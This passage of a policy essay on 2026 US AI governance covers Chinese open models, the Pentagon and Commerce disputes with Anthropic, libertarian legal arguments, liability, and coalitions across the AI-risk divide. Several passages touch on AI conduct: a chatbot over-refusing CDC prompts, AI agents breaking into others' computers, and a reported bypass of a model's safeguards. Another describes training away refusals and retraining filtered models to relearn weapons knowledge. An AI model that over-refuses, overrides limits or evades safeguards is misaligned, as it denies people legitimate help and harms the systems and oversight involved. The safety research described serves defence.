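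The researchers had much less money at stake, though they had an interest in keeping models they could study. They could consistently support both Amodei's tests and the letter's defence of access. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* took roughly that position, proposing to allow any model into the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

### From August to the House chairmen's report

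After the letter, the administration focused on making American open models more competitive. Under a voluntary framework dated 31 July, companies could submit closed models for review before release. The White House kept the text private, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly exempted open models once developers released them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

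By mid-November officials were considering a milder measure than a ban, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the aim as discouraging use of the models without angering industry or Beijing.

Two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted more. They chair the committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party, and on 20 November they published the results of a seven-month investigation. Trump had returned only hours earlier from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In their foreword for the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), the chairmen compared the Chinese models to telephone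 equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and made significant use of them. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. Over the previous year, Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models.

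DoorDash's evidence does not fit the Huawei comparison very well. The company said it would need up to six months to replace a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. A company would also keep the weights it had already downloaded, although the chairmen could answer that future models may cost more. They noted that some new licences require large users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

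Their security concerns are more substantial. They cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cited reports that someone had breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Most evidence on hacking comes from simulated attacks, but this attack was real. It is still unclear how much the attacker would have achieved with other tools.

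The report has 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Even these critics of China did not make a general ban on private use a main demand. Their proposal to give American open developers access to government computers is close to a request in the July letter.

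### Whether a ban could be enforced

By early December the government had not imposed a general ban. Khawam's article for Lawfare, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The size of K3 helps to explain why. If a company compresses each weight to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes:

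2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

Someone with a one-gigabit connection could copy K3's weights in a little over three hours. Preventing this would be about as hopeless as stopping the spread of PGP in the 1990s, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. But running the model would take at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Few companies own those chips, so most would rent them, and the government can give orders to American cloud companies. A ban could therefore keep K3 out of most American businesses, but it would do much less about smaller models that run on a laptop, or about criminals who rent machines abroad.

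The Entity List would probably accomplish less than its supporters hope, because it mainly restricts what Americans may sell or transfer to a listed company. Z.ai was already on the list, but Hugging Face still used a Z.ai model to investigate the July break-in.

Restrictions on federal contractors would be easier to enforce because the government can refuse to pay, but officials would still have to find out which model a product contains. Developers can rename a downloaded model, train it further and build it into another product. Anysphere's customers learned that Cursor relied on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it.

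## Libertarian responses to government action against Anthropic

The US government found it much easier to stop an American company's closed model than a Chinese company's downloadable one. In June 2026 it cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's best models with a single letter. Anthropic was already in court over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Many libertarians disliked the company's politics and suspected it of using fear to win rules that would protect it. The best-known libertarian and civil-liberties organisations still defended it in both disputes, though they often disagreed about what rules, if any, should apply to AI.

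### The Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the military version of Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

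In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave him three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the label treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential.

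Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

A strict libertarian has no complaint about the Pentagon choosing another supplier, because Anthropic was free to set its terms and the Pentagon was free to reject them. But the order to contractors also restricted whom private companies could deal with in their own business, which any libertarian would call coercion.

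### The letter of 12 June

The second dispute began with a government action that Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* dates to Friday 12 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not immediately separate its users by nationality, so it blocked both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

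Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Reason, citing Axios, reports that Amazon had urgently warned the White House that it could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that if the government recalled every model for flaws like these, companies could release almost none.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) notes that the administration published an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the letter. The two are separate documents, though some accounts call the letter an executive order. The letter was also separate from the Pentagon dispute, which involved a different department, legal power and stated reason.

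### Two courts on the same quarrel

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Her ruling covered the February and March orders, not the June letter. The table shows where each action stood by late autumn.

| Government action | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by federal agencies | 27 February | Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | 27 February | Lin blocked it |
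| Supply-chain designation under a military procurement law | 3 March | Lin set it aside |
| Supply-chain designation under a 2018 security law | 3 March | The appeals court in Washington upheld it |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Off the market for nearly three weeks; neither court ruled on it |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the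 contract. Lin did not believe this, because the same two restrictions had been in force for years while the Pentagon granted the company a high security clearance. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the penalties.

The government's lawyers in the national-security case repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Hobbyists complain about the same kind of over-refusal.

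The challenge to the second designation had to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April had declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and that the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version.

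This reading should worry libertarians more than the loss to Anthropic, because every AI company trains new versions. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. So if alignment training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could use the label against almost any supplier that refused its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, made a similar point about whichever company replaced Anthropic. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not restrictions a company openly states and enforces.

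The appeals court's majority did have a practical concern, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. An army is entitled to avoid such a model, but it can do that by buying a different one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

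### Who defended the company

Five organisations supported Anthropic in a joint brief to Lin's court. They included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech; the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group; and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online and has members of many political persuasions. The *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) called the Pentagon's conduct a "temper tantrum" and argued that it was retaliation, a claim Lin accepted. The brief also argued that Claude's safeguards are themselves protected expression, because people at Anthropic decided what Claude should say and what it should refuse.

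Writing for EFF in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomes the ruling but acknowledges that Lin did not decide the second claim. That claim matters a great deal to the dispute over censorship, because critics such as Mona Wang and Kerem Göksel call a company's alignment training censorship. On FIRE's theory, the company is speaking when its model refuses a request, and an official who orders the company to stop such refusals is the censor. A user may still find a refusal absurd, just as a reader may dislike which letters a newspaper prints.

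The June letter drew responses from people who openly disagreed with Anthropic about regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both favor light rules for technology, wrote that the intervention was "nothing to celebrate" even for those who disliked the company's strategy. They expected companies to delay new models if the government could withdraw one without explaining why (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). In Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown thought the order looked like retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. The timing makes this plausible, but Amazon's warning gave officials another motive, and Anthropic did not accuse them of retaliation.

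Cato's response was less predictable. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) judged the letter by whether people could know the rules in advance, whether officials had clear authority to act, and whether the government treated like cases alike. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, few people had expected export controls on a chatbot, and lawyers doubted that the controls covered one. The government also had not restricted other companies' models with advanced hacking abilities. Frazier still wanted Congress to pass a framework for governing AI, and he quoted with approval Anthropic's statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

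That is a libertarian argument for legislation, based on the idea that a published rule restrains officials as well as companies. It would not persuade Tosin Akintola, who objected to Amodei's proposed federal law because it would give the government the final say over which models reach the market. But the government had already made such a decision in June without any new law, so rejecting a framework does not guarantee that the government will leave companies alone.

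Not everyone on the right objected to the Pentagon's actions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, complained that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. His institute is nationalist rather than libertarian, and its disagreement with Cato shows that opposing "woke AI" and opposing state power are different principles.

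### Whether Anthropic brought it on itself

Some critics were less sympathetic. Two days after the letter, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that it had. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. In the same passage, he called for outside assessment and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", neither of which Lutnick's letter offered. Lutnick also used existing export controls, as Congress had not given him the power that Amodei wanted.

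The critics' better argument is that anyone who tells officials a technology is extremely dangerous should expect little say in how those officials respond. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of Anthropic's and Amodei's public writing in 2026. About 5 words in every 1,000 related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. The count shows that Anthropic warned more often, but not that the warnings caused the ban.

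In one article, EFF called the export controls arbitrary but thought Anthropic had helped create the alarm by describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public. EFF saw nothing in Mythos dangerous enough to justify treating it differently from competing models. Anthropic could therefore expect EFF's help in court.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it declined in July to sign the letter defending open-weight models after making, in her view, the same argument for itself six weeks earlier. The two arguments are only partly alike, since in June Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power but expressly accepted that the government should have such a power. An open-source developer may fairly reply that a power to block releases would harm developers of open models more than it harmed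 Anthropic, which got its models back on the market within three weeks.

### Code as speech

EFF based its objection to the June controls on a case it had helped to bring in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech. An appeals court agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999. The majority objected especially that the licensing system let officials refuse permission without clear standards or prompt review by a court.

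That objection fits Lutnick's letter well, but *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people in technology often suppose. The full appeals court withdrew the 1999 opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The judges had also limited their reasoning to source code, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and had said they were not ruling on all software.

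Later courts kept the principle but narrowed its effect. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges may consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The following year a third court upheld an order forbidding a hackers' magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but treated the order as a restriction on what the program did rather than on what it expressed. Under these rulings, the government must justify a restriction on code, but courts may still uphold it.

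### Whether model weights qualify

Weights are harder to fit into this tradition than source code, because people don't write them and can't read them. A cryptographer can learn Bernstein's method by studying Snuffle, but a person learns nothing from studying a printed page of weights, even if a computer can use them to write a sonnet or attack a bank. A court might therefore treat weights as more like a machine than a text.

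There are reasons to protect model weights as speech even though people can't read them unaided. Publishing weights passes information to other researchers, who study it with software, as astronomers do with their data. In a 2011 case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information is speech. Americans also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download a Chinese model could cite that case, though a court would probably ask whether the government feared the views the model expresses or its ability to break into computers.

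Courts would probably uphold a licensing rule for weights if the government could prove a serious danger, apply clear standards and give the developer a quick hearing. They would almost certainly strike down a ban on models that express political views the government dislikes. Weights may therefore count as speech and still be subject to the safety rules that some open-source developers hope to avoid.

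*Bernstein* also fits open developers better than Anthropic. Bernstein wanted to publish his work, as does anyone who releases weights. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to a service, so its strongest claim concerns Claude's answers and refusals. FIRE therefore relied on a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court found that compiling and arranging other people's posts can be expressive. Courts have not settled whether this extends to a model's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

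That lawsuit raises a problem for libertarians who want to replace regulation with liability. If everything a model produces is the company's protected speech, people harmed by the model will find it harder to sue. Libertarians can protect a company's choice of values and still hold it responsible when its agent breaks into somebody's computer, but only if they treat some of what a model does as conduct rather than speech.

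### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to protect computing by statute instead of waiting for the courts. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It lets state and local governments restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is close to the strictest test courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, later adopted a model version of the law.

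Such a law would have been useless to Anthropic, because a state cannot bind the Pentagon or overrule federal export controls. It would help a hobbyist in Montana if a town tried to restrict the computers in his garage. It might also help a company fight a state law like SB 1047. But preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether a narrower or less burdensome rule could do the same job, and it is reasonable to make the state prove that none could.

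The protection has other limits. It covers only "lawful" purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. A later legislature can also repeal an ordinary statute, so some New Hampshire legislators have proposed putting the right in the state constitution instead. The Montana law also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a policy for managing the risks, so even the legislators most eager to protect computing accepted some safety requirements.

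### Liability and extreme risk

Libertarians agreed more easily on opposing the Pentagon than on what should happen if AI does serious harm. Their published arguments fall into three positions, though no good survey measures how many libertarians hold each one.

Some libertarians object to nearly every safety rule made in advance. The philosophical basis for this position is the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that force is justified only against an act that invades someone's person or property, or threatens to do so immediately. Training a model does neither. Steven Greenhut makes a more practical argument in Reason. He found his conversations with a chatbot creepy and does not deny that such systems can misbehave, but he thinks legislators who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cannot control machines that baffle their own makers. He expects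 new rules to cause lawsuits over vague language and protect large companies from start-ups. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, who is not a strict libertarian, likewise dismissed an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI" that would hold models up in long queues.

Greenhut is probably right that officials would be bad at fine adjustments. But the June letter suggests that officials can stop a closed model quite easily, even if they understand little about it. His argument also applies to the companies, since a developer who cannot explain a model will have trouble promising that it is safe.

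A second group would let companies build what they like but make them pay for the damage. Akintola argued a version of this in Reason in October, under a headline against blaming AI laboratories for what hackers do with their tools. He distinguished such misuse from cases in which a laboratory's own agents had broken into other people's systems. He wrote that there was no sign of malice in those cases, but "that doesn't excuse negligence". Alignment researchers would want liability to fall this way, because a company would pay for its own model's misbehaviour but not for every crime committed with it. In September, a non-profit sued OpenAI under a California law that forbids "knowingly" entering a computer system without permission. The case may show whether existing law can assign liability this way, and a court may have to decide what a company knew when its agent acted alone.

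Liability works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. To use invented figures, suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

Average harm prevented each year: 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

Average saving to the company: 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million

The precaution is worth taking at any price below $5 billion, but a company that cares only about its own losses will refuse to pay more than $250 million, because it can go bankrupt and leave its victims with the remaining losses. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that companies pay something for risks no insurer could cover. Neither measure helps with an event after which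 there is nobody left to sue.

For that reason a third group accepts some state action before any harm occurs. Vitalik Buterin would start with liability and, if that proved insufficient, go as far as a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. EFF, which is not libertarian but shares the suspicion of export controls, accepts that the hacking risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known defence of a minimal state, that people may forbid an activity that puts others at serious risk, even though many who engage in it would never hurt anyone. He thought they must compensate people disadvantaged by a ban on a normal activity, such as driving, but not someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on others.

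Much therefore depends on whether training a powerful model is more like driving or more like Russian roulette, and libertarians disagree about this because they disagree about how dangerous it is. A libertarian who took the danger seriously could still have rejected Lutnick's letter because it gave few reasons and singled out one company although others sold models with similar abilities, and because the government did not compensate the customers who lost Fable 5.

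## Coalitions across the divide and the legitimacy of alignment research

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still work on the same problems, and a few have always belonged to both sides. The research group EleutherAI began by copying a closed model so anyone could use it, and it has since done safety research with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### EleutherAI's move into safety research

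Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. They relied on volunteers and donated computing time. By early 2022, according to its own history, the group had published a large collection of training text and several models, one of which was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.

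EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* called AI safety one of the most important problems anyone could work on, but still argued for releasing a model. The group said that researchers without much money needed a large model's weights to study how it worked, and that they should start before models became truly dangerous. It also thought withholding its own copy would achieve little. It guessed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3, which showed how simple such a model was to build, and it listed several other groups that were already building one.

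They did set a limit at a quadrillion weights. They would not release a model that large, because nobody could know what it might do. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 0.3% of that number, so no developer has come near the limit by size alone. But their reason for the limit applies to much smaller models than they expected, since GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised its own developer.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* says its members had trained models only because they could not otherwise get access to one. Other developers were now releasing models, so the group could turn to alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Leahy and Black had left to start Conjecture, an alignment company that did not publish its models by default, though Leahy stayed on EleutherAI's board. He now works for ControlAI,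 which campaigns against superintelligence.

EleutherAI, which now has 15 staff, describes large models as promising and potentially dangerous, and it rejects leaving decisions about them to the employees of a few companies. Many hobbyists and safety researchers could agree with both positions.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

EleutherAI's best-known safety project is based on the hobbyists' main technical point, that anyone who has the weights can train away a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study by EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that had never learned the dangerous material. In a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complained that developers usually adapt safeguards designed for closed models to open ones, where they are trivial to bypass.

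The researchers began with 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons, which were harmless in themselves but a reasonable stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An AI model extracted key terms from them, and a program then flagged any document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those that looked safe. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing.

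The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the weapons-related questions. When the researchers trained them further on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

That sounds like a lot of training, but it costs very little. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the attack needs

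6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about nine chip-hours, or less than $20 at the 2024 chip prices used earlier for SB 1047. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who got this far could easily continue. They are more hopeful that the cost of good training text will hold attackers back. The test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and reliable material on real weapons would be harder to obtain.

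A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example from a web search, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined this with further training. Filtering seems to work on precise facts but not on general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is therefore a measure against misuse and would not make a deceptive model honest.

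Filtering is also the first technique in Ball and Hackemann's account of how a censor could use alignment research. Here, though, outsiders can check the work, because the researchers published their code and models, including the unfiltered one, but they withheld the text they had removed. They deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so the missing 8% must include plenty of ordinary biology. Filtering is a good safeguard because it is harder to undo than a refusal, but a hobbyist who wants to study viruses could dislike it for the same reason.

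The paper acknowledges help with the hardware from Prime Intellect, the decentralised-training start-up. Such collaboration has continued. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) had co-authors from Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a safety research group. EleutherAI and FAR.AI also run a research programme on safer ways to train open models.

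### Mozilla's statement and the Columbia Convening

EleutherAI's staff reached this position through research, while others tried to reach it through meetings. In October 2023, as Britain prepared its first AI safety summit, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated a joint statement on safety and openness. The signers, who eventually numbered more than 1,800, granted that open models carry risks, but said that closed ones do too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. In the statement's best-known line, they called openness "an antidote not a poison". The slogan was effective when governments were hearing mostly from the large laboratories, but it gave no guidance on whether any model should stay closed.

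Looking for something more practical, the same two organisations then brought more than 45 people to San Francisco on 19 November 2024 for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Their co-authors came from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the whole industry. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the idea of marginal risk, also took part.

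The participants mapped the tools developers could use to make products built on open models safer, and the tools that were missing. Someone who downloads a model has to find and install their own filters, and the participants found that many safety tools duplicated one another or did not work together. Tests in languages other than English were scarce, as were defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

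They proposed five priorities for research:

- ways for the people an AI system affects to help set its safety rules;
- content filters that can keep up with new uses;
- shared safety tools for the whole open ecosystem;
- stronger safeguards for agents;
- a broader list of harms, including military use and damage to the environment.

Some of this went into the French government's AI summit in February 2025. The meeting of open-source advocates asked for better content filters. Many hobbyists complain about such filters, but one that a developer can choose, inspect and switch off leaves the decision with the developer. In October 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models of this kind, which check text against rules written by whoever runs the filter.

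The participants agreed more easily because they set the hardest questions aside. They concentrated on accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left attacks by capable, determined adversaries for later. François and colleagues mention alignment as one of several meanings of "safety", but their list of risks does not include a model escaping human control. They acknowledge that their focus left out important risks. A safety researcher who fears superintelligence could support every proposal and still think the main danger had not been addressed.

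### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

A much stranger coalition formed two years later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, people from nearly every camp in the dispute published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

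In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Hendrycks thought they all recognised the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is the greater good. The table shows what each group could probably accept in the text and what the text avoids.

| Group | Examples | Likely common ground | Question left out |
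|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | Max Tegmark, Nate Soares, Connor Leahy | Racing towards self-improving AI is reckless | Whether to ban it |
| Open-source figures | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the investor Joseph Jacks | One company should not hold so much power | Whether anyone may publish dangerous weights |
| Accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") | A reputation for safety is a commercial weapon | Whether AI should slow down at all |
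| Ethics researchers and critics | Rumman Chowdhury, Émile Torres | Companies use talk of safety to serve themselves | What to do about harms happening now |

The wording made this possible. The first sentence accuses Anthropic of building the self-improving AI it warns about, and Verdon could sign that charge of hypocrisy without believing the warning. "Self-serving regulation" can also be read in different ways. An accelerationist will take it to mean that Anthropic asked for too much regulation, in order to shut out competitors, but Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

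The alliance is also less balanced than the headlines suggested. Of the 92 signers named on the statement's website, only about seven are known mainly for open-source work or accelerationism. Roughly twenty work for groups that campaign about AI risk, and many of the rest are professors. The total passed 1,000 within a week, but a long list of professors does not show what open-source developers think.

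Readers could also get different impressions of who had organised the statement. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that the centre had led the statement. The centre wasn't hiding its involvement, since the website lists its email addresses as contacts. But people who suspect safety groups of staging public opinion will notice the discrepancy, and the press release could easily have been clearer.

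Anthropic replied in general terms. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company wanted to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. Nolan found that some former allies no longer believed this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

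The statement refutes the simplest version of the capture theory, in which safety researchers and Anthropic form one lobby, but it doesn't give its signers anything further to work on together. If Congress proposed a ban on self-improving AI, Tegmark and Verdon would presumably take opposite sides.

### Transparency and whistleblowers

Rules that make closed companies disclose more are more likely to keep such people together. In October 2024 Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 then at the free-market Mercatus Center, wrote an article for *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he did not trust it to handle superhuman AI responsibly. They disagreed about how much regulation AI needed but agreed that leading companies should tell the public about important new abilities, publish the goals and principles they train into their models, explain why they consider a model safe, and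 protect employees who raise concerns.

Each camp has its own reason to want AI laboratories to disclose more. Safety researchers would learn what happens inside the laboratories. Libertarians might accept disclosure because it doesn't require an official to approve a model, and people who distrust chatbots could read the instructions behind a refusal. Developers of open models would have little to add, since outsiders can already study what they publish, although they may still need to disclose test results and training methods.

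Whistleblower protection became a cause in 2024, after journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime, and building a dangerous model may break no law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger of catastrophe, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who trains models may not be protected. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties.

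Disclosure rules are still regulation and can meet opposition, as Andreessen Horowitz's objections to SB 53 showed. Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from taking a risk it has openly announced. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending divided people into two camps again. Leading the Future, the committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funds, largely from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. Its organisers modelled it on Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee, which spent about $40 million in 2024 opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who lost his re-election race.

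Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, responded with Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026. In March, a committee affiliated with Public First backed Representative Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary in North Carolina, which she won narrowly.

One close primary and Brown's defeat are little evidence of what voters think of AI. Both industries' committees have often paid for advertisements about immigration, Donald Trump or a candidate's character that never mention their own business, and they also like to back probable winners. The spending is more informative about the donors. It confirmed open-source critics' suspicion that an AI company was paying for the campaign to regulate AI, and safety advocates' suspicion that other AI companies and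 their investors were paying to prevent regulation.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

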